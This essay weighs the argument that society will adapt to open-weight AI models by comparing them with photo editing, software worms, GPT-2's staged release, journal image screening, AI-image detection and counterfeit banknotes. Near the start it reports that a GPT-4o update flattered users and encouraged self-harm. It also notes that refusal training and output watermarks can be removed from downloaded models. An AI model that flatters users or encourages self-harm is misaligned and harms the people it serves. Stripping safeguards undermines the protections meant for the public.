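# How society adapted to photo editing, spam, computer viruses and encryption, and what that shows about open AI models

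## The argument that society adapts to widely available technology

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified at a United States Senate hearing on regulating artificial intelligence. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use language models, the kind of AI that produces text, to predict what voters think and then influence them. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman called this one of the areas of greatest concern. He compared it to the arrival of the image editor Photoshop and said AI would be "like that, but on steroids". Edited pictures fooled people for a while, he said, but people "pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be photoshopped".

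Altman was speaking about AI in general, not about models that anyone can download. In the same answer, he called for regulation, public education and responsible conduct by companies, so he was not suggesting that people would adapt without help. He had also proposed in his opening statement that the government consider licensing and testing models above some level of capability. Other people, both before and since, have used the comparison to defend releasing AI models to the public. They group photo editing with email spam, computer viruses and encryption as cases in which a powerful information tool reached everybody and society coped.

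### Open and closed models

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models open source, although most releases leave out the training data and the training process (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Frontier models are the most capable at a given time, whether open or closed.

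The maker of a closed model can still limit misuse and fix problems after release. Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, screens queries for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A downloaded model has no such supervision. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because it has no access to the downloaded copies.

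Safeguards inside the model do not solve this. A developer can publish a filter together with the weights, but any user can switch it off. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (further training) on a small number of harmful examples undid that refusal. The person who misuses the model does not need the skill to do this, because someone else can remove the safeguards and post the altered model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models are already in circulation.

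Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Developers also do not always choose when a model's weights become public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, with a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

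Some good reasons to release a model's weights don't depend on how society adapted to earlier technologies. Businesses can run an open model on their own machines, which keeps their data in-house and usually costs less. Researchers can study how the model works internally. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, considers the prevention of concentrated power the clearest argument for openness. AI models are also dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, and supporters of openness use the historical argument to answer the objection that harmful users will download them too.

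### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier dual-use information tools spread to nearly everyone who wanted them.
2. The harm that followed stayed bearable.
3. It stayed bearable largely because exposure to the tool prompted people to build defences.
4. Open AI models resemble those tools in the respects that mattered.
5. Therefore open AI models should spread too.

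The historical record can directly support the first two premises. The causal claim needs more evidence, because harm may have stayed low for reasons unrelated to exposure, such as the tool being weak or few people wanting to misuse it. A list of tools that spread without disaster also leaves out the technologies that governments kept scarce. History alone cannot show that AI is similar to these tools, because that depends on what the models can do, which changes from year to year.

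Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, makes one of the broadest versions of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard observes that anyone may build a computer or make paper, and that the law normally pursues the person who does harm with a general-purpose tool, not the toolmaker. Howard would regulate the uses of AI in the same way. Howard also argues that because most people are not criminals, giving everyone full access to the best models would put far more skilled people to work on defence than on attack. This second argument is persuasive where defenders can pool their work, but less so where one attacker can do great damage before the majority has responded.

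Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make the strongest recent version of this argument, and a more cautious one, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They compare controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons, which was enormously expensive but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, its core techniques are well known, and open models are at most a few months behind closed ones. A government that wanted to keep capabilities scarce would have to restrict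 open weights and even paid access to closed models, then tighten its controls as the technology improved.

Kapoor and Narayanan counter this with examples of past adaptation. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next across a network, did billions of dollars of damage. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, build sturdier browsers and operating systems, automate testing and improve patching (a patch is a change to software that removes a flaw). Governments did not restrict access to computers or the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to software that finds flaws automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, while a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs make the program follow each path. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone could download them. Kapoor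 and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. They also cite encryption, which the US government tried to control and which later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that these technologies did harm while society adapted. For a time, they write, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run. But they argue that restriction cannot be the main defence, and they propose investing in resilience, the capacity to adapt to harm, withstand it and recover from it.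 In biology, for example, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA whether or not they restrict AI models.

The essay therefore supports a narrower claim than "society will cope". It treats adaptation as work that somebody has to fund and organise, and says the US government has been poor at it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives grounds for the same worry. It finds little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI harms. It puts the UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems at up to £4 million in total, compared with private investment in generative AI of $33.9 billion in 2024. The essay's examples are also limited, because worms and automated bug-finders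 both belong to computer security, where defenders can repair the thing under attack.

### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. This definition takes the capability's spread as given and counts as adaptation whatever the rest of society changes in response. The distinction is modeled on climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from building sea walls.

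They describe a causal chain with five links. Somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Training a model to refuse certain requests, or keeping its weights private, acts on development or diffusion. They name three types of adaptation, one acting on each of the three later links.

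The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Avoidance makes this use harder or less worthwhile. The company can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and the state can threaten credible punishment. Defence tries to stop messages that have been sent from causing the initial harm, which here is access to secret files. The company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious email, and limit access to the most sensitive documents to a few people, who must also get a colleague's approval. Remedy begins once the criminal has the files and is selling them to a foreign state, which might copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses. The company could have planted false documents among the real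 ones. Governments could discourage employees with the necessary practical knowledge from going to work for the buyer.

Some adaptation happens by itself, but Bernardi and colleagues expect most of it to need planning. British pedestrians became safer partly through their own caution and partly through speed limits and road safety campaigns. Measures against smoking took decades, even after its dangers were widely known. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, to cover resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. The cycle takes time, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that it may fail where damage is permanent and comes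 before the response.

The paper therefore presents adaptation as a complement to restriction. Restrictions become less effective as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Yet the paper also recommends that companies release frontier systems in stages, so that society has longer to prepare. An advocate of open release can accept the case for adaptation and reject staged release, but needs a further reason, usually that openness itself speeds up the defence.

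### The GPT-2 dispute and the security analogy

That claim had its first large test in AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. OpenAI published a small version and held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, explains that the time between releases allowed it to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

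Many researchers objected. Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academic specialists responded mostly negatively, and that some thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. Others tried to rebuild the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several attempts fully or partly succeeded, and that the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced a plan to publish a copy in open defiance.

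Hugh Zhang used Photoshop to make this argument in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), four years before Altman's testimony. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing and fake video. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, Zhang reasoned, but a deceptive tool loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Zhang argued that Photoshop had done little damage because everyone had heard of it, and that the same would be true of GPT-2. But Zhang also wrote that sufficiently dangerous destructive technology should never be easy to obtain. That exception matters more for later models, which can help with hacking and biology as well as writing.

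Eric Zelikman answered Zhang in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman wrote that people use photographs mostly to reinforce what they say in words, but use words to communicate nearly everything. Fake text could also do harm even if no single item deceived anyone, by making it look as if thousands of people held an opinion. Zelikman found the available adaptations unattractive: websites could end anonymity, readers could withdraw into small circles of people they trusted, or everyone could write at such length that machines could not keep up. Zelikman did agree with Zhang that awareness of a technology is essential to countering it.

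*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) found that the rest of the dispute drew heavily on computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics also took their reasoning from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published the code. They argued that malicious actors could easily build their own, that knowledge of an attack helps people prepare for it, and that "security through obscurity" does not work. Richard Socher of the software company Salesforce first said that such models were not dangerous, then said that they were and that this was a reason to publish. Two master's students at Brown University released a replica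 of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about a month that is common for software flaws.

In November 2019 OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. It also reported that outside researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. People rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. No disaster followed the release, but a model this limited could not have shown how society would handle a strong one. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise to MIT Technology Review by saying that the field would need historical examples of its own and so far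 had none.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe set out the conditions under which the security researchers' reasoning holds. They ask about the offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge, that is, whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders more. Their factors are these:

| Factor | What to ask about attackers | What to ask about defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Would they have discovered the knowledge, or got it from one another, without publication? | Would they have found it, or known of the danger, anyway? |
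| Capacity to absorb and apply | Will they notice and understand it? How much else do they need? Can they turn defensive knowledge to attack? | Can they understand it and turn it to defence? |
| Resources for finding solutions | | How many more people will work on a defence once the knowledge is public? |
| Availability of solutions | | Will a superficial change remove the weakness? Can defenders detect the attack, and does detection suffice? Could the attack overwhelm any defence? |
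| Cost of spreading the solution | | Can one organisation impose it centrally, or must many people act? Will they? |

The most common argument that a release makes no difference is counterfactual possession, the claim that attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this argument where attackers could make the discovery themselves. They reject it where the claim is that another research group would soon publish the same thing, because every group could use that excuse. They say researchers should instead ask what the whole field should do. Publication makes the most difference, they add, to people who can apply a result but could not have produced it. For model weights, that includes anyone who can run a model but cannot afford to train one.

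Nearly every row of the table favours publishing software flaws. Attackers may well find a flaw unaided, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. The case for publishing is weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. The case is weakest for uranium enrichment. If scientists had published its details in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but no better able to protect their own, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judged the case for publishing to be weaker for AI than for software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting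 a familiar voice, that nobody can patch.

### Six questions for each case

A past success supports open release only if the conditions behind it also hold for AI. Six questions bring those conditions out.

1. What did people fear, and what happened? If the feared harm never came, society may have adapted, or the danger may have been small from the start.
2. How fast did the tool spread, and how long did defence take? Harm accumulates in the interval. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability.
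3. Who had to act? Some harms pass through a chokepoint, a place where a few actors can stop a harm that many actors cause. Others shrink only when millions of people change what they do.
4. What limited the damage of one misuse? A society can learn from repeated small harms, but it may not get the chance if the first instance is catastrophic.
5. Did restriction work, and did availability help defenders? These need separate answers, because controls can fail even where openness does defenders no good.
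6. What did adaptation cost, and what harm remained? The costs include money, lost convenience and lost privacy, often for people who never used the tool. Residual harm is the harm that continues after observers have judged that society has adapted.

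## Photo editing software and trust in photographs

Photographers faked pictures long before they had computers. In the 1860s the Boston engraver William Mumler sold portraits in which a dead relative seemed to hover behind the sitter, and Soviet retouchers later erased officials from group photographs after Stalin had them shot. Honest news photographers also adjusted their prints in the darkroom. Gary Hershorn, a Reuters photo editor quoted in CBS News' *A Short Step From Cleaning To Altering?*, explained that photographers could make only those changes on a computer that the profession had already accepted in the darkroom.

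A convincing darkroom composite took skill and time. In the early 1980s magazines and newspapers began to use digital retouching machines, most often from the company Scitex. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids* says these machines were very expensive but made alteration far easier. Adobe released Photoshop in 1990 and made similar techniques available on ordinary desktop computers. Out-Law News (2003) reported that the program was so popular that its name was becoming a verb. Governments did not restrict who could buy it, although Adobe later blocked it from opening images of banknotes.

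People feared that nobody would be able to tell when a photograph had been edited. *Now You See It, Now You Don’t*, an early article in the Ryerson Review of Journalism, described "electronic wizardry that can imperceptibly alter photographs". A scanner divides a picture into millions of dots and stores each as a code, and the operator can then rearrange and copy the dots endlessly. If the edits left no visible trace, a photograph could no longer serve as evidence that something had happened.

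### Newsroom scandals and rules

The best-known early case predates Photoshop. The February 1982 cover of *National Geographic* showed a camel train in front of the pyramids at Giza. Gordon Gahan's photograph was horizontal, so the magazine's staff moved the pyramids closer together to fit the vertical cover. The Museum of Hoaxes suggests that the change might have gone unnoticed if Gahan had not complained. The editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended it as a new point of view, as if the photographer had stood a few feet to one side, according to a 1984 *New York Times* article quoted by the Bronx Documentary Center.

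The magazine later abandoned that defence. Goldberg (2016), then the magazine's editor, writes in *How We Spot Altered Pictures* that the outcry was deserved and that photographers on assignment must now hand in their raw files, the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor. The magazine also requests raw files for stock pictures and readers' submissions, and if none exists, editors ask detailed questions about how the picture was made. Editors can compare a raw file with the finished picture without any special talent for spotting fakes. The checks are imperfect, and in 2010 the magazine published a reader's photograph that it later learned was doctored.

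The Reuters case of August 2006 shows a faster response. Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer, had supplied Reuters with a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air strike. It had been altered in Photoshop to show more and darker smoke. Bloggers noticed within a day. Charles Johnson of the blog Little Green Footballs, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, pointed out that real smoke does not contain repeating symmetrical patterns. Reuters stopped working with Hajj the next day and reviewed Hajj's other work. It found a second picture, altered to show an Israeli fighter jet dropping three flares instead of one, and withdrew all 920 of Hajj's photographs from sale, according to a news agency report in the NZ Herald. Hajj denied deliberate manipulation and said the aim had been to remove dust marks.

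The following January, Reuters (2007) announced that only senior photo editors would handle sensitive images and that a revised code of conduct set strict technical limits on Photoshop use. Reuters had also dismissed its chief photographer for the Middle East over the handling of the case. Other organisations imposed similar penalties. The Associated Press dismissed the photographer Narciso Contreras for removing an object from a picture and withdrew Contreras's archive (British Journal of Photography, *Reuters maintains dogged silence on allegations of ‘staged images’*).

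These penalties can deter photographers because an agency knows who supplied each picture and the photographers hope to sell more pictures to it. An agency can't impose them on someone who posts a picture online anonymously. The scandals also don't show how many altered pictures editors missed. In a 2015 global survey of photojournalists, 25% admitted that they at least sometimes altered the content of their photographs.

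### Whether people learned to spot fakes

Altman is probably right that people came to understand that images might be photoshopped. Listeners may easily take his remark as the stronger claim that people learned to tell which images were fake. The survey figure above comes from a study that tested this ability directly.

*Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) reports two online experiments run 27 years after Photoshop's release. In the first, 707 people each looked at ten photographs, five of them altered, with no time limit. There were five kinds of alteration: airbrushing a face, adding or removing an object, distorting the geometry of a building or tree, making a shadow fall the wrong way, and all four at once. Participants said whether they thought each photograph had been digitally altered and, if so, picked the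 altered part from a grid of nine regions. The second experiment had 659 participants and used photographs that one of the researchers had taken, which ruled out earlier editing. Everyone had to pick one of twelve regions, even for photographs they thought were genuine.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs recognised as altered | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Original photographs recognised as original | 72% | 58% | 50% |
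| Alterations correctly located | 45% | 56% | 24% and 17% |

People did only slightly better than chance, and they often could not locate the change in a picture they had correctly called altered. This happened in 18% of cases in the second experiment, where participants both noticed and located a little under half of the alterations. They caught more of the physically impossible changes than the plausible ones in the first experiment, but fewer in the second. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) ran seven more experiments, reported in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, and again found poor detection.

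One result partly supports Altman. Participants who believed that most photographs they came across were manipulated were slightly better at recognising altered ones, and in the first experiment they did this without calling more originals fake. But the task was easier than spotting fakes in ordinary life, because participants knew that some pictures were fake and typically spent about half a minute on each. There is no comparable test from 1990, so the study cannot show whether people had improved, only that many still could not recognise altered photographs.

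Most of the adaptation therefore took place in the institutions that handle pictures. *National Geographic* checked the raw file, Reuters restricted who could approve a sensitive image, and both could drop a supplier. Courts had a similar safeguard before Photoshop existed. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness confirms that a photograph is fair and accurate. Nightingale and colleagues consider this too weak, since the witness may lie or may not know that the picture was changed, but it means a court need not rely on the picture alone. Individual viewers still mattered in the Reuters case, where one blogger was enough to warn everyone else. That kind of detection depends on thousands of people examining a picture, so it does little for a victim who is the only one to receive it.

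### Image screening in scientific journals

Scientific journals publish figures on how well their rules work, which newsrooms rarely do. In 2002, staff at the *Journal of Cell Biology* were reformatting a figure in an accepted paper when they found that somebody had adjusted a single band in a Western blot, a test that displays proteins as dark bands. The change affected what the data appeared to show. The editors revoked the acceptance and began screening the images in every accepted paper, according to the journal's *History*. They have since revoked about 1% of acceptances, either because manipulation affected the interpretation of the data or because authors could not produce the original images.

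The editors used Photoshop itself for this. Tompa's *Finding the false* describes how they turned the brightness and contrast up and down, which can reveal signs of cutting and pasting that are invisible at normal settings. This gives limited support to the idea that a widely available tool helps defenders as well as forgers, because the editors needed the program for their own office and would have had it even if the public did not.

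For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016), Bik searched 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014 for images that appeared twice but supposedly showed different experiments. Casadevall and Fang checked every suspected case, and all three had to agree. They found such duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%. About 29% of these were simple repeats, which could easily be honest mistakes. In about 46% the repeated image was shifted, rotated or flipped, and in 25% it was altered, for example by copying a band within a blot.

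The rate stayed below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then remained around 4% or higher. Bik and colleagues name image-editing software as one possible cause. They also mention stronger pressure to publish, scientists preparing their own figures, and the low resolution of older images, which may have hidden earlier manipulation.

Rates also differed greatly between journals, from 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology* to 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*. Screening may not account for the whole difference, since journals also vary in how many images they print and who submits to them, but a fortyfold gap is hard to explain without it. Screening controls only what a journal itself publishes, and Bik and colleagues warned that researchers might simply take bad papers to journals that do not check.

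Screening spread slowly. The *Journal of Cell Biology* says that many journals copied its guidelines but only a few enforced them by checking every image. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes 15 journals, had specialists looking for splicing from 2013 but could not reliably find duplicates until it adopted the software Imagetwin in 2023. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) report in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* that in the first year staff found image problems in 410 of 2,627 screened manuscripts, and 248 of these were duplications. Most were mistakes that authors could correct, and the society revoked six acceptances.

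Chaturvedi and colleagues report a duplication rate of 3.9% and conclude that it has not risen since Bik's study. They divide the 248 cases by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts. Among the 2,627 manuscripts they describe as screened, the rate is about 9.4%, which weakens their claim that the rate is stable. The case for screening early is stronger, because resolving a problem took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time before publication and up to ten hours afterwards. The society now screens routinely when authors submit revisions.

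By 2026 several large publishers were using such tools. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) lists Imagetwin, Proofig and Springer Nature's own SnappShot. Papers with image problems that were published earlier remain in the literature. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) found such problems in 40% of the articles it examined on one kind of brain haemorrhage, and publishers had corrected few of them.

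### Harms that editors could not stop

Advertisers continued to retouch photographs openly. Out-Law News reported that in 2003 the magazine *GQ* slimmed the actress Kate Winslet in its pictures, and the film distributor Miramax slimmed Queen Latifah in an advertisement for *Chicago*. Both changes drew criticism, but the editorial checks that caught Hajj offered no protection because the publishers had ordered the changes themselves. Readers may know that advertisers retouch bodies and still be unable to tell from a photograph what a particular person looks like.

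Faked intimate images are the more serious remaining harm. Photoshop let anyone with some practice put a real person's face on a naked body, and AI tools have since removed the need for practice. Zhang's argument that public awareness protects people from a deceptive tool fails for these pictures, because they can humiliate and intimidate the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake. Checking them against other sources does not help either, because the people who pass them on do not care whether they are real.

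The remaining remedies are to punish people who publish harmful images and to remove the images. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and gave online platforms a year to set up a process for taking such images down within 48 hours of a valid request. The law can make sites remove the pictures, but it can't prevent an image model running on someone's home computer from producing them.

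### Detecting AI-made images

Recent experiments differ widely on how well people can tell AI images from real photographs. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. The study had about 50,000 participants, according to *What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025), a later paper that reviews this research. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people and found an average accuracy of 54%. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people and found 85%.

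Much of the difference comes from the choice of pictures. Pavão deliberately selected difficult images, and accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Kim and Kim used portraits that ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 produced in July 2025, and many participants recognised them by their texture or painting-like look. The first experiment in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) also used faces from ChatGPT, yet participants recognised only 20% of them as synthetic, far worse than guessing. The average from any one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how well people will judge the next picture they see, and a forger can discard the attempts that look wrong.

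Kim and Kim's result is the best recent evidence for the view that people adapt through exposure. Participants who said they often saw AI images did better than those who did not. But accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade among people using phones, so some groups are much easier to fool even where the average is high. In an experiment summarised in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, training people by showing them typical flaws raised their accuracy on faces from 48% to 59%. Such flaws tend to disappear as image generators improve.

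Software may replace the human eye in detecting AI-generated portraits. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the best AI models that can interpret pictures now do this better than young adults, although they are worse at estimating how reliable their own answers are.

Expertise did not help scientists spot forged research images. For *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026), Luo, Tang and colleagues asked ChatGPT in plain language to change 52 published Western blots and photographs of tumours so that they supported a different result. Each image took five to ten attempts on average, and the researchers discarded the failures. They then showed the originals and the forgeries to 24 researchers with doctorates who regularly review papers. The reviewers were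 right 50.5% of the time. They recognised 38.5% of the forgeries and wrongly suspected the same share of the genuine images. The best of three commercial detectors did better, but Luo and colleagues judged that editors could not depend on it.

AI-generated images can get past some of the checks that journals introduced after 2002. Turning up the contrast exposes a pasted edge, and duplication software looks for copied regions, but a generated image may contain neither. Luo and colleagues propose that journals demand the original uncropped images, check the data that cameras store in the file, and ask reviewers to look for results that make no biological sense. The first proposal is the raw-file rule that *National Geographic* already uses. It should work better than visual inspection because a forger would have to invent a whole set of consistent originals, but it will eventually fail if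 models learn to produce those too.

### Provenance labels

Technology companies have tried to build the check on sources into image files. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed record of the image's origin, any edits and any use of AI. The signature lets software detect later tampering with the record. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and *Dream machine* (2026) reports that most major camera makers supported the standard by late 2025.

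The record is voluntary, and screenshots and most website uploads remove it, so a missing record proves nothing about a photograph. Even an intact record covers only the history of the file, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out, and a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene.

Social media companies have promised to use these records and hidden watermarks to label AI content for their users. The news site Indicator tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items and again found inconsistent labelling. One reason is that companies do not read each other's marks. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, noted that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI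 that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a larger audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They uploaded content from ten popular AI tools, all of it carrying standard provenance signals, and the platforms labelled 61%. This suggests some progress since 2025, though the two tests used different platforms and tools. Experts also reviewed 500 real posts on subjects such as elections and public health. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

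Since August 2026 the European Union has required companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks on their output, with a few extra months to comply for systems already on sale. The EU also requires people to disclose deepfakes, but it exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which covers many social media users.

Open models weaken this approach more than any gap in enforcement does, because users can switch off the marking just as they can switch off a filter. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) makes the same point about schemes for tracing images to their makers, which need the cooperation of whoever operates the generator. *Dream machine* recounts that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued for "fingerprinting real media" instead. That would still work as open models spread, because honest photographers have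 a reason to keep the fingerprint attached. But it only works once viewers expect a fingerprint and treat its absence as a warning, and for now most genuine pictures online do not have one.

### Distrust of real pictures

Awareness of fakes is harmful if it makes people doubt everything. There were signs of this with ordinary photo editing. In Nightingale and colleagues' second experiment, participants wrongly called 42% of untouched photographs altered.

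In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) studied a year of discussions on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people discuss whether pictures and videos are real. Some members post an item whose origin they already know and reveal the answer later, so Elmas could score the group on 285 posts. The group was right 72% of the time. It mistook a third of the real items for AI and missed a fifth of the AI ones. It also grew more suspicious over the year. The odds of it mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month, but it got better at catching AI items at roughly the same pace, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

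People who join such a forum are probably more suspicious than most, and they choose difficult examples, so these rates do not describe the general public, but the members' reasoning is still informative. About 70% of the comments that gave a reason relied on how the item looked or sounded, and only 4% tried to trace where it came from. Tracing appeared about four times as often in the forum software's summaries of whole discussions, because the few people who had looked for the source had told the others.

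## Home-made banknotes: scanners, printers and redesigned money

Central banks worried about the same scanners and image editors as newspapers did. A counterfeit banknote is also a faked picture, but whoever is left holding it loses money, because central banks do not reimburse them. Central banks were in a better position to respond than newspapers because they made the originals and could change them.

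### Counterfeiting on home equipment

Before the 1980s, counterfeiting required skilled printers, expensive presses and a criminal network large enough to distribute the notes. *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown, 2007) describes how cheaper equipment changed this in Canada. Colour photocopiers in offices and copy shops came first. Then, during the 1990s, anyone with a personal computer and an inkjet printer could make a passable copy of a note's image.

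The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, recorded the same change in figures reported in the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), a study for the US government. Digital equipment produced less than 1% of the fakes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54%, by value, in 2005. Among the illegal printing operations that investigators shut down, the share using digital methods rose from under 20% in 1995 to 93% in 2001. Digital methods made up a larger share of operations than of fakes partly because a typical amateur printed very little. The council described "hobbyists" with a median age of perhaps 18, who made a few $20 notes at a time and spent them in shops or gave them to friends to spend. Some of their notes were impressive, but others were printed on only one side.

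The council put the value of fakes passed in the United States at a roughly constant $40 million to $50 million a year, so amateurs seem to have taken over much of the trade without enlarging it. But in Canada, the number of fake notes passed rose from 21,200 in 1992 to 552,700 in 2004, about 26 times as many, according to the Bank of Canada's *The prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada*.

Fakes also made shops distrust real money. In 2001 a single operation in Windsor, Ontario, put about 63,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. These were sophisticated copies, not a hobbyist's work. There were only about four fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes, yet roughly 15% of shops between Windsor and Montreal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes.

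### Detection code in editing software

One response was to design imaging tools that would not copy banknotes. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting by computer, according to the Bank for International Settlements (2004). The technology company Digimarc wrote the detection code for the central banks. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman told GCN (2004) that the banks offered it free to makers of imaging products.

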